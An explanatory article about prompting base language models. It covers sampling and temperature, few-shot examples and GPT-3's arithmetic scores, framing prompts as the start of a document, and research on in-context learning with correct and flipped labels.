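# Getting a base language model to do a task it is capable of: prompting as alignment

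## Base models, and why ability does not guarantee performance

A base language model is a neural network trained only to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It has not yet been trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation. It can still translate, summarise, add numbers or answer questions about history, because people do all of these things in writing, and learning to predict that writing gives the model some competence at them. But it may not do them on request, because it only continues the text of the request, which is called the prompt. Whether the continuation is useful depends heavily on how the user writes the prompt. People who work with base models treat prompt writing as a way to align the model with a task without changing the model itself.

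### Predicting and sampling text

The pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. For any text so far, the model returns a probability for every token that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, give the example "So long and thanks for". Their model assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, a program draws one of these at random according to its probability, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. After "all", the word "the" has a probability of 0.77, so the chance of the continuation "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The same multiplication works for a continuation of any length, with tokens t₁ to tₙ:

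$$p(\text{continuation} \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

To the user, a base model is only this conditional distribution. The user controls what the distribution is conditioned on and how the program samples from it.

The main setting for the drawing is temperature. Before it produces probabilities, the model computes a raw score s(w) for each token w. Lecture slides from the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* give the formula that turns scores into probabilities at temperature T:

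$$P_T(w) = \frac{e^{s(w)/T}}{\sum_{w'} e^{s(w')/T}}$$

At T = 1 the formula returns the model's ordinary distribution. In the example above, lowering T to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.58 and cuts that of "that" from 0.08 to 0.02. Raising T to 2 flattens the distribution, giving "all" 0.35 and "that" 0.15. As T approaches zero, the program picks the most likely token every time, which is called greedy decoding. In the slides' example, greedy decoding continues "The city of Paris is…" with "the capital of France", while unrestricted sampling can produce "accordion Tuesday gravel". Nucleus sampling, a common compromise, draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a set share, such as 0.9.

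Sampling is random, so a single answer is weak evidence about a model. Researchers therefore use pass@1, the probability that one sampled answer is correct, and pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer to a problem is independently correct with probability p, then pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that solves a problem one time in twenty has a pass@1 of 5% on it and a pass@50 of about 92%. Somebody still has to pick the correct answer out of the fifty, so a high pass@k is most useful where answers are easy to check.

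### Why a question can lead to another question

A base model can answer questions because answers often follow questions in its training text. Jurafsky and Martin point out that the web is full of lists of frequently asked questions. So after "Q: Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'? A:" a good model gives a high probability to "Charles", and then to "Darwin".

The same reasoning predicts failures. An instruction to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old could come from a parent's message, but it could also come from a list of writing exercises, where the next line is another exercise. In an earlier draft of the textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) reproduce an output that fits the second case, in which an early GPT model continued the moon-landing request with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." When asked to translate "The small dog" into French, the model added an English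 sentence in which the small dog crossed the road. Both outputs are reasonable guesses about what comes next in some document, and the prompts did little to rule those documents out.

A little probability makes the point more exact. Let d stand for the kind of document that the prompt might belong to. Then

$$p(\text{correct} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{d} p(d \mid \text{prompt}) \; p(\text{correct} \mid d, \text{prompt})$$

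The sum describes the network's predictions, but the network need not compute them in these two steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model assigns 40% probability to documents where an answer comes next and 60% to lists of further questions, and that in the first kind it answers correctly 95% of the time. Its score on the bare question is 38%. An evaluator who saw only this score would probably conclude that the model hardly knew the subject. A prompt that made an answer nearly certain to come next would raise the same model's score to about 95%.

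In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues at OpenAI tried to get GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, to write news stories by giving it a plausible first sentence. GPT-3 often continued the sentence as if it were a tweet, adding replies and follow-up tweets. The researchers then put three existing news articles at the start of the prompt, followed by the title and subtitle of the story they wanted. With this prompt and the same weights, GPT-3 reliably produced short articles. About 80 people in the United States judged whether articles of about 200 words were written by a person or a machine. They were right 52% of the time on GPT-3's articles, where guessing would give 50%, and 86% of the time on articles from a deliberately bad model.

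### What examples did for GPT-3's arithmetic

Brown and colleagues also set the vocabulary people still use for such prompts. A zero-shot prompt states the task without a worked example, a one-shot prompt includes one example, and a few-shot prompt includes a handful or more. In their experiments, "few" usually meant between 10 and 100, limited by the 2,048 tokens GPT-3 could take in at once. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed in all three settings. Doing a task from examples in the prompt, without changing the weights, is called in-context learning.

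As a measure of what language models can do, GPT-3's arithmetic is now history. It remains a clean demonstration of what a prompt can change, because every problem has exactly one right answer and the experimenters could generate as many fresh problems as they liked. They wrote 2,000 random problems for each task, phrased as questions such as "What is 48 plus 76?", and counted an answer only if it was exactly right. The few-shot prompts held 50 solved problems. These are the percentages correct for the full-size model in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*:

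| Prompt | 2-digit addition | 3-digit addition | 4-digit addition | 5-digit addition | 2-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.9 | 34.2 | 4.0 | 0.7 | 19.8 |
| One-shot | 99.6 | 65.5 | 14.0 | 3.5 | 27.4 |
| Few-shot | 100.0 | 80.4 | 25.5 | 9.3 | 29.2 |

On two-digit addition, one example closes nearly the whole gap. A single solved sum probably didn't teach the model to add, since it contains no rule for carrying and covers only one pair of numbers out of ten thousand. More likely, GPT-3 could already add two-digit numbers, and the example made it clearer what kind of text came next and what an answer should look like. The same effect is larger on three-digit addition, where GPT-3 failed about two times in three when given only bare questions, but the same weights could get four in five right with examples.

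On longer sums, however, GPT-3 still gets most answers wrong after fifty examples. It misses three in four on four-digit addition and nine in ten on five-digit addition, even though its scores are about six and thirteen times higher than with no examples. On two-digit multiplication, going from one example to fifty adds less than two points. When Brown and colleagues looked through GPT-3's wrong answers, they often found mistakes such as failing to carry a 1. These calculation errors suggest that the model had by then identified the task and was failing at the sum.

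A different prompt might still have done better, since the table covers only three prompts of one style, none of which shows any working. *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers*, from MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL), describes a small test of a "scratchpad" prompt, whose three examples spell out the steps of the addition. On 100 pairs of numbers at each length, this first scratchpad did not help. The notes suggest that the scratchpad may have been badly designed, or that GPT-3 may have been fitted too closely to the plain question-and-answer format. In either case, the model's real limit would remain unknown.

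Two checks in the original paper help rule out less interesting explanations of the table. The first tested whether the model had memorized the answers. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their three-digit problems and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions, far too few to account for the scores. (The search covered two ways of writing a sum, so it could have missed others.) The second compared models of different sizes. A smaller version of GPT-3, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit addition and subtraction right only about half the time even with examples, and every other operation less than 10% of the time. The full model with no examples beat all the smaller models with fifty. Good examples bring out an ability that a model has fully or mostly acquired in training, but they were a poor substitute for that ability in models that lacked it.

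The benefit of including examples varies a great deal between tasks. On the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples and 71.2% with many, a modest gain. On word analogies that used to appear in the SAT, the American college entrance exam, it scored 53.7% zero-shot, 59.1% one-shot and 65.2% few-shot. The average applicant scored 57%, so one example was enough to move GPT-3 from below average to above it.

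Results varied most on puzzles with scrambled letters. When GPT-3 had to remove random punctuation and spaces inserted between the letters of a word, its accuracy rose from 8.3% with no examples to 45.4% with one and 67.2% with 100. When it had to read a word spelled backwards, accuracy stayed below 0.5% in every setting, even though 100 solved examples make the task clear. Brown and colleagues note that letter puzzles are awkward for a model whose tokens average about 0.7 of a word, since it has to break those tokens apart before rearranging the letters. They also suspect that GPT-3 learned some of these puzzles from the prompt itself, because they are so artificial that the training data probably contained few of them. Examples may therefore do more on some tasks than cue an existing ability, as they seem to do for two-digit addition. Brown and colleagues deliberately leave open how much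 a model learns a task from examples rather than recognising one it has met before.

### Capability, and the narrow sense of alignment

A model's capability is what some prompt, sampling method or a little extra training can get it to do. Its performance is what it does with a particular prompt. Elicitation means getting a model to show a capability it already has, and the elicitation gap is how far its performance under a given prompt falls short of that capability. For GPT-3 on three-digit addition, the gap under a zero-shot prompt was at least 46 percentage points. It may be larger, because the few-shot score used to calculate it is only the best result that Brown and colleagues obtained, and they did not try training GPT-3 on the task.

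A high score shows that the model can do the task, if memorisation has been ruled out. A low score is weaker evidence that it can't, because the problem may be the prompt rather than the model, and it takes tests designed for the purpose to tell which.

In much of AI safety, "alignment" refers to whether a system's goals or values fit those of the people it affects. In their 2025 draft, Jurafsky and Martin use "model alignment" for the training that makes models more helpful and less harmful. Prompting involves a narrower sense, in which a model is task-aligned when it does the task the user wants. When GPT-3 wrote tweets for a user who wanted news, it was capable of the task but misaligned with the user. Putting three articles in the prompt fixed that without changing the model's values. A base model that translates faithfully under one prompt can still produce abuse or false medical advice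 under another, sometimes after an innocent opening. The narrow sense is also the one used in a 2020 argument that alignment would overtake capability as the limit on how useful larger models are.

Few people now use a base model directly. They use assistants that have gone through post-training, which is any later training that shapes how the model behaves. A common form is instruction tuning, which Jurafsky and Martin describe as continuing to train a base model on a dataset of instructions paired with suitable responses. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) traces how this changed what users had to do. With GPT-3, they had to supply the examples and the formatting, so a capable model could be very hard to use. From GPT-3.5 onwards, users told an assistant what they wanted instead of showing the model a pattern. The wording of a request still mattered, and the paper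 lists sensitivity to the prompt among the weaknesses that have persisted through every generation up to GPT-5.

Base models remain important to researchers and developers. Researchers compare them with their post-trained versions to find out which abilities and habits came from which stage of training. Some developers publish a base model's weights, and others download them to build their own assistants or specialised tools, often with far less computing power than the original training took. Every post-trained assistant also began as a base model, so anyone planning its post-training needs to know what the model can already do, and giving it a question with no other context is a poor way to find out.

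## Writing the prompt as the start of a document that would contain the answer

A better way is to write the start of a document in which the answer would come next. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, stated this as a rule in 2020, soon after GPT-3 appeared. He said to write a prompt so that human writing beginning with it would probably contain what you want. A weak model can still answer a good prompt badly.

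Bayes' rule shows which prompts satisfy Wentworth's rule. Let d₁ be a kind of document in which the answer comes next, and d₂ a kind in which something else does. Then

$$\frac{p(d_1 \mid \text{prompt})}{p(d_2 \mid \text{prompt})} = \frac{p(d_1)}{p(d_2)} \times \frac{p(\text{prompt} \mid d_1)}{p(\text{prompt} \mid d_2)}$$

The user can't change p(d₁)/p(d₂), which reflects how common the two kinds are in the training text, but can choose words for the prompt that fit d₁ better than d₂. Suppose the unwanted kind is four times as common. A line that is 100 times more likely to appear in the wanted kind changes the odds of the wanted kind from 1:4 to 25:1, which raises its probability from 20% to about 96%. A line that is equally likely in both doesn't change the odds, however clear it seems to the person who wrote it.

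Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion from experience with GPT-3. They point out that the model's predictions cover the ways any person might continue a text, so a prompt has to be consistent with the continuation the user wants and inconsistent with the others. Their example is the prompt "Translate French to English:" followed by a French sentence. The most common failure is that the model writes another French sentence. Adding a line break after the French, asking for a translation of "this French sentence", and putting the sentence in quotation marks all help, but each still leaves some document in which more French could follow. The most reliable version puts "French:" before the sentence and "English:" at the end, after which almost nothing but a translation makes sense.

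### One task in five drafts

To apply this rule, the prompt writer decides what kind of document the prompt belongs to, who is supposedly writing it and for whom, exactly where the answer must begin, and what will mark its end. For example, a user might want a short summary of a 600-word newspaper article about a town that is closing its bridge for repairs. The outputs below illustrate what a base model would probably write; they are not from real runs.

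If a prompt says "Summarise this article." and then gives a 600-word news article, a base model would probably add another paragraph of news, such as "Residents can comment on the plans until 14 March." The prompt ends with the end of a news story, which on the web is usually followed by more news, related links or readers' comments. The instruction is 600 words back, and it would also suit a school worksheet, where the line after the article might be "Now answer these questions."

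Moving the request to the end of the prompt makes the answer begin where the model starts writing. But if the prompt is an article followed only by "Summary:", the model might write "Council approves bridge closure. Tags: transport, local news. Posted by admin." This is a kind of summary, but it reads like a website record. The label "Summary:" appears in website records as well as in reports and study notes, and the prompt doesn't indicate which of these the document is.

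A third draft therefore specifies the kind of document, its author and its reader. It opens by explaining that a council's press officer sends councillors the day's local news each morning, with a three-sentence summary of each article in plain English. The labels "Article:" and "Summary:" mark the parts. The model would probably write three usable sentences, then "Article:" again and an invented story about a leaking school roof. Continuing with another article is a good prediction because a news briefing has more than one item.

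The fourth draft keeps the same prompt but changes the program to stop generating as soon as "Article:" appears. This string, called a stop sequence, works best when it would naturally come next in the document, as it does here. The user now gets only three sentences, though the first may copy the article's opening line and leave out why the bridge is closing.

To fix that, the last draft writes the first words of the summary itself, a technique called prefilling:

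```
Each morning the council's press officer sends councillors the day's
local news, with a three-sentence summary of each article in plain English.

Article: [full text of the article]

Summary: The bridge will close for six weeks because
```

The model would probably go on to give the reason, for example that inspectors found cracks in two supports. Prefilling can also cause errors. If the summary began "The closure will cost local shops", the most likely continuation would be a sum of money, whether or not the article included one. A smaller problem is that a stray space at the end of the prompt can make the next token harder to predict, because many models treat a space as part of the following word's token.

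### How much the framing changed GPT-3's translations

Reynolds and McDonell measured how framing affects French-to-English translation on a standard set of sentences, using Babbage and Curie, two smaller versions of GPT-3. Their "simple colon" prompt is the pair of labels described above. Another prompt, "master translator", says that a French phrase is provided and that "the masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English:". They compared these with prompts in the style of OpenAI's original GPT-3 paper. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how much the wording overlaps with a human translation.

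| Prompt | Examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's style, rerun | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's style, rerun | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| OpenAI's style, rerun | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Simple colon | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Simple colon | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Simple colon | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Master translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On Curie, two labels with no examples beat ten examples in OpenAI's style by more than five points. Adding ten examples to the labels gained only 0.1 more. This fits the view that the examples mostly showed GPT-3 which task to do, and that the labels did this just as well. On Babbage, the labels alone scored slightly below OpenAI's ten-example prompt, but the master translator prompt scored above it.

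Adding a single example to the colon prompt made it perform worse on both models. Reynolds and McDonell read the outputs and found that GPT-3 had treated the example as an earlier part of the same story and included content from it in the translation.

The result is good evidence that OpenAI's zero-shot score understated what the model could do, since a change of labels nearly doubled the score on Curie. It doesn't establish that zero-shot prompts beat few-shot prompts. None of the new prompts reached the 38.3 that OpenAI had reported, using 64 examples, for a model that Reynolds and McDonell take to be Curie. They couldn't rerun the 64-example test because of limits on the service. Their rerun of OpenAI's one-example prompt scored 24.1 where OpenAI had reported 31.4, so something else differed between the two set-ups, and only the scores in the table are safe to compare with one another.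 They also tested only one task.

### The supposed author

The translator prompt includes the word "masterful" to make a good translation more likely than a poor one. The word made no visible difference on Curie, but the supposed author seems to matter more in fiction. Arram Sabeti (2020), in *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality*, gave GPT-3 four prompts with the same invented title and author but different opening lines, and published the first five stories from each. One story under "Here is an award winning short story:" begins with a crowd gathered to see a ship "like pilgrims at an altar". One under "I wrote this short story plz enjoy:" begins by promising not to lie about an incident in 1999 that "happened to my family and I". Sabeti had ranked the openings in advance by expected story quality, and judged that the stories came out in that order. Nobody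 rated the stories blind, and five per opening is a small sample. At least one story under the lowest-ranked opening, about a hungry hunter with a can of beans, is better than that ranking suggests.

Choosing an author for the text can also replace a list of requirements. Reynolds and McDonell suggest that a user who wants thorough, simple explanations, and wants to be corrected when wrong, should set up a conversation between a teacher and a student. A prompt that states those requirements outright could just as well be the start of a comic dialogue in which one speaker finds fault with everything. If the model has to fill in the author's name, though, it follows what people tend to write, and the person it names may not be the best qualified. In one of Reynolds and McDonell's prompts, a fictional machine finds the ideal expert to say how humanity should keep advanced AI aligned with human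 interests, and GPT-3 filled in "Elon Musk" as the expert.

Newer evidence suggests that base models contain something like a stock of such authors. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found a direction in the internal activity of the post-trained versions of two models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, that corresponds to the assistant character. It then steered the base versions along the same direction while they completed sentences in which a speaker describes their own purpose and traits. The completions shifted towards helpful kinds of people and mentioned religious or spiritual purposes less often. A helpful human author was apparently available before any post-training, so a prompt only has to make that author likely.

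### Letting the model reject a question

The kind of document also affects which answers fit. In 2020 Kevin Lacker asked GPT-3 how many eyes the sun has, and it answered one. In the question-and-answer format Lacker used, every question gets an answer, so a false answer fits better than an objection to the question. Nick Cammarata, then at OpenAI, added two examples and an introduction describing a conversation with a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense. GPT-3 then began to reject nonsense questions.

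Sabeti's *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* (2020) tested the idea on more questions. With Cammarata's prompt, GPT-3 gave "yo", the start of a rejection, a 36% probability as the first token after "How many bonks are in a quoit?", against 17.5% for "A". When forced to start with "A", it wrote that a quoit has two bonks. The prompt made a rejection the most likely reply but not a certain one, so the method depended on greedy decoding.

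Using a longer prompt with more examples, Sabeti found that GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. Nobody could be expected to answer five of the seven sensible questions it rejected, such as one asking for Larry Page's email password. The 29 include "How does a computer hard drive work?", which GPT-3 rejected at first. Sabeti noticed that both examples beginning with "How" were nonsense, and GPT-3 accepted the question once the prompt also had two sensible "How" examples. A nonsense example about rainbows and Hawaii similarly led GPT-3 to reject three reasonable questions about rainbows in Hawaii.

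Ernest Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones rather than sense from nonsense. Davis's prompt allowed a third reply, "I don't know", for meaningful questions the model couldn't answer. GPT-3 still rejected as nonsense a question about whether there are as many muses as planets, and it answered "I don't know" when asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. Davis concluded that it did better than chance on a very small sample but was not reliable. The prompt made rejection an available reply, but GPT-3 was still poor at choosing when to use it. By then OpenAI also sold instruction-tuned models under the GPT-3 name, so Davis may not have tested a base model.

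### What goes wrong, and how it shows

Most failures of a document-style prompt are easy to recognise from the output.

| Failure | How it shows | What to change first |
|---|---|---|
| Changed genre | An advert, review or copyright notice appears in place of the answer | Add a heading or label that only the right kind of document would have |
| Invented questions | More questions or exercises follow, with no answers | End the prompt where an answer has to start |
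| Loops | The same sentence or list item keeps coming back | Sample less greedily, and remove repetition from the prompt |
| Running past the answer | A good answer, then a new article, question or speaker | Stop at the label that would open the next item |
| Careless quality | The answer is on topic but vague, misspelled or wrong | Correct the prompt's own errors and suppose a more careful author |

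The output can change genre even when a prompt mostly works. In 4 of 24 attempts, Sabeti's story prompts produced something other than a story, such as a summary or a copyright notice. Loops persist because a text that has repeated a line twice is quite likely to repeat it again, and greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token.

A careless answer is the hardest failure to catch because it looks like a lack of ability, whereas a copyright notice or a page of new questions is plainly not an attempt at the task. Reynolds and McDonell saw similar non-attempts in translation, where GPT-3 sometimes wrote more French, or a row of underscores as if for a student to fill in. They recommend that benchmarks report scores both with and without such cases, because an average that mixes them with bad translations hides the reason for a low score.

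### When the likely next text is not human

Wentworth's rule is to consider what human writing would contain, which was a fair approximation for GPT-3. It is less accurate for recent base models because much of their training text was not written by people. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst 2026) compares two families of models. The Pythia models were trained on the Pile, which was compiled before transcripts of AI assistants were widely available, while OLMo 2's pretraining text includes such transcripts. But the stock phrases with which assistants deny being conscious are rare in OLMo 2's pretraining text, and are frequent only in the example dialogues used for post-training. A chat with an assistant has therefore become a more likely kind of document, but a base model won't necessarily have all of a finished assistant's habits.

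Some developers add this material on purpose. The Allen Institute for AI's *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the last 100 billion tokens of general training before long-context training were about 8% synthetic reasoning, 6% instructions with responses, and 14% synthetic questions and answers. The stated aim was to prepare the base model for post-training. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* (2026) says that most models released as "base" have some instruction data "baked in", and the company published a separate checkpoint, TrueBase, without any. But TrueBase wasn't trained only on human writing either. Arcee's full dataset of 17 trillion tokens includes over 8 trillion synthetic ones, and TrueBase saw 10 trillion tokens. If the full training run used the whole dataset, at least 1 trillion of the tokens TrueBase saw must be synthetic, because the other 7 trillion can't include all of the synthetic ones.

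These mixtures can reverse the usual advice. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 maths problems to several base models and had another model judge whether each response tried to answer or just continued the text. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often when a template presented the problem as part of a conversation. DeepSeek-V3-Base, which the paper calls "a nearly pure base model", answered bare questions least often. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time without a template.

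On five maths benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% when given only the question and 23.8% when also given four worked examples. With a template describing a user and an assistant who reasons before answering, it averaged 0.0%. That template is a sensible opening by Wentworth's rule, since such a conversation would contain an answer. A lack of ability at maths can't explain the zero, because the same weights did far better on the bare questions. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers had trained the model on questions joined directly to their answers, though they couldn't confirm this as outsiders. Such training would make a bare question the opening most like the model's training data.

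The rule still holds if "human writing" is replaced with "text like this model's training text", but it becomes harder to apply. Anyone who reads widely can guess what follows a headline or a French sentence labelled "French:", but few people outside a developer know what follows a question in its synthetic data. It is therefore worth trying the bare question as well as the carefully framed one on an unfamiliar base model, even though the bare question was the worst choice for GPT-3.

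## Choosing, labelling and ordering examples

Researchers disagree about why solved examples in a prompt help. Some think the examples show the model which task to do, out of those it already knows, while others think the model learns something new from them. If examples only identify the task, their answers needn't be right, but if the model learns from them, it will also learn from wrong answers.

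### Examples as evidence about the task

Reynolds and McDonell called the first view "task location". They argued that a handful of translated sentences can't teach anyone French, so GPT-3 must get its vocabulary and grammar from its weights and use the examples to find the task.

Xie, Liang and colleagues formalised this idea in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). They assume that every document in the training text has a hidden "concept" that governs how it continues. For instance, a short biography tends to go from name to nationality to occupation. A model that predicts such documents well has to infer the concept from the earlier sentences, and it can do the same with a list of examples. After "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability.

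If c stands for a hidden task and y for an answer, the account comes down to one equation (Xie and colleagues write it as an integral):

$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{c} p(y \mid \text{prompt}, c) \; p(c \mid \text{prompt})$$

This is the earlier sum over kinds of document, but over tasks instead. Each example multiplies the odds of the wanted task by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the example is under that task as under the alternatives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the wanted task starts at odds of 1 to 9 and that every example is five times as probable under it. The odds become 5 to 9 after one example, 25 to 9 after two and 125 to 9 after three, so the probability of the wanted task rises from 10% to 36%, 74% and then 93%. A fourth example would add only about five points. From then on, the score depends mostly on how well the model does the task,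 which may be why GPT-3 gained so little on two-digit multiplication between one example and fifty.

There is a complication, which is that a list of unrelated examples doesn't look like a real document. A biography of Einstein rarely turns to Gandhi after one fact. Xie and colleagues proved that the model's preferred answer still approaches the best one for the wanted task θ* as examples accumulate, if every rival concept θ satisfies

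$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} KL_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) > \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

The left side sums how differently the two concepts predict each of an example's k tokens. The right side is the misleading evidence introduced by restarting at each example and by the separators between them. So an example has to provide enough evidence about the task to outweigh this misleading evidence. Longer examples can therefore help, since inputs as well as answers carry information about the task. When Xie and colleagues trained small networks on artificial documents built this way, accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the examples.

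The theorem assumes that the wanted task is among the concepts behind the training text, and that the model has fitted that text perfectly. It doesn't establish that arbitrary prompts in ordinary language work this way, as *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out. Tests on real models have given mixed results. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) used a Bayesian model to predict how readily a language model would adopt reversed sentiment labels as the researchers added examples and altered its internal activity. The predictions correlated with the language model's behaviour at 0.96 on data not used to fit the Bayesian model.

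However, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found in *From Prompts to Posteriors* that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update beliefs in context. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) recounts 2024 tests of a related requirement, that a model's predictions shouldn't drift on average while it extends the data itself without outside evidence. The predictions did drift on several toy tasks. The simple multiplication above also gives the same odds for any order of examples, but real models are often sensitive to order. The Bayesian account is useful for estimating how quickly examples should help, but it is a poor guide to exact probabilities.

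### What happens when the labels are wrong

If examples only identify the task, it shouldn't matter much whether their labels are correct. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested this on six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters. Five were base models, including GPT-3, and the sixth had extra training in using examples. Each prompt held 16 examples of a task such as sentiment analysis or multiple-choice questions, and the researchers replaced the correct labels with random ones. Across 26 datasets (six for the two largest models), scores for nearly all the models fell by 0 to 5 points. The average fall was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

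Other changes reduced performance more. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups tested. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label directly. Examples evidently helped by showing what the inputs looked like and which answers were possible, as task location predicts.

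But random labels are a fairly mild test, because with two possible labels about half of the random ones are correct, and the examples contain no consistent wrong rule for the model to pick up. Flipping every label creates such a rule. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), by researchers at Google and Stanford, describes experiments with 16 flipped examples per label. Answers were scored against the true labels, so a model that followed the examples would score well below 50%. The accuracy of Google's base model PaLM fell as low as 31%. GPT-3's fell only to about chance, as if the examples had cancelled the ordinary meaning of the labels without establishing the new one.

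The sharpest fall, from 90.3% to 22.5%, was in text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The instruction-tuned version of PaLM never fell below chance, so post-training doesn't affect all models the same way here. The same researchers also used "foo" and "bar" as labels, so that only the examples showed what the labels meant. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the two smaller PaLM models scored around chance, and the largest, with 540 billion parameters, scored well above it.

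PaLM's 31% is hard to explain if the model just recognised sentiment analysis and did it as usual. A defender of task location could reply that "sentiment analysis with the labels swapped" is also a hidden task, just a rare one. If its prior odds were 1 to 10,000 and each example favoured it by a factor of 5, it would become the more probable task after six examples. Consistent with this, *Belief Dynamics* found that flipping labels took many more examples than adopting a persona. But if the list of hidden tasks is long enough to include every possible rule, nothing would count as learning, and the two views differ only in vocabulary.

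Model size doesn't fully determine whether a model can learn flipped labels either. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models followed flipped labels on 51.6% of film reviews in one dataset and 52.6% in another, which is about chance. But *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that even models with 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters could learn them on some tasks. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), flipping the labels usually made the LLaMA and Falcon models significantly less accurate, over 100 runs for each comparison.

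Evidence from inside the models also suggests that they use examples both to recognise a task and to learn one. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) distinguishes two groups of attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text. One group mainly recognises tasks and the other mainly learns them. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) showed that a prompt affects a transformer block as a small change to some of its weights would. That makes learning from examples easier to picture, but the equivalence holds for any context, including a plain heading, so it can't show what examples in particular do.

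Labelling the examples correctly is the safe policy. A few random errors may do little harm, but a strong model can reproduce a consistent mistake, and a base model given examples that contain faulty code may write more of it.

### How many examples to use

Most of the gain usually comes from the first several examples. Min and colleagues saw little improvement beyond eight, whether the labels were correct or random. A single example can even lower accuracy. In Zhao, Wallace and colleagues' *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 topics. Its accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one, largely because it kept repeating that example's topic.

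Newer models still have this problem. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) tested five small instruction-tuned models with between 0 and 15 examples on three datasets, where the task was to judge whether one text supports another. When the prompt had only one example, using one that showed support gave the best score in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, although many of the differences were within the noise. The best number of examples varied. Llama 3.1 8B did best on every dataset with one, while Gemma 2 9B did best with 10 or 15. On one dataset, Phi-4-mini gave almost everything the same label until it had more than five examples, and with 15 it nearly matched Gemma.

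Longer context windows later made it possible to use hundreds of examples, which is called "many-shot" prompting. The usual reference is Agarwal and colleagues (2024). *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites their work as evidence that many-shot prompting can compete with fine-tuning, or further training on the task. But *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) notes that Agarwal and colleagues didn't always get their best result from the largest number of examples.

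Follow-up studies have found the same limit at different numbers of examples. *AdapShot* (2026) tried up to 1,024. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76% on science questions with 256 examples and 73% with 512, and ran out of memory beyond that. Qwen2.5 7B peaked at 256 on a different task. On algebra problems, *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (2025) found that scores levelled off at around 10 examples and mostly fell after 50. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) reports that using 250 to 400 examples led to lower scores than using a few on three maths and science tests, partly because the model made more formatting errors.

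Prompt length may be part of the cause. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) lengthened prompts with more and more good material, and scores first rose, then fell below those of a prompt with no examples. More examples also can't supply knowledge that a model lacks. In the *AdapShot* experiments, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model given 1,024 examples still answered only 23% of TriviaQA's general-knowledge questions.

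Models trained to reason before answering seem to be an exception to the early plateau. Chung and colleagues gave models up to 128 maths problems with worked solutions. Llama 3.3 70B got worse as the number of examples grew. Qwen3 14B, a reasoning model, improved from 66.2% on geometry with 16 examples to 73.1% with 128, while writing 24% less reasoning. All of these models are post-trained, so the result may not carry over to base models.

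### Which examples to choose

Examples should vary in everything except the task. The Bayesian calculation treats each example as separate evidence, but three reviews that all praise an actor provide little more evidence than one, and they fit the narrower task of spotting praise for actors as well as the intended one. Sabeti's nonsense detector from 2020 had this fault. Both of its "How" examples were nonsense, so it rejected a sensible "How" question. The survey *Efficient Task Adaptation in Large Language Models* (2026) lists methods that choose varied sets automatically, such as determinantal point processes, which assign lower probability to sets whose examples are more alike.

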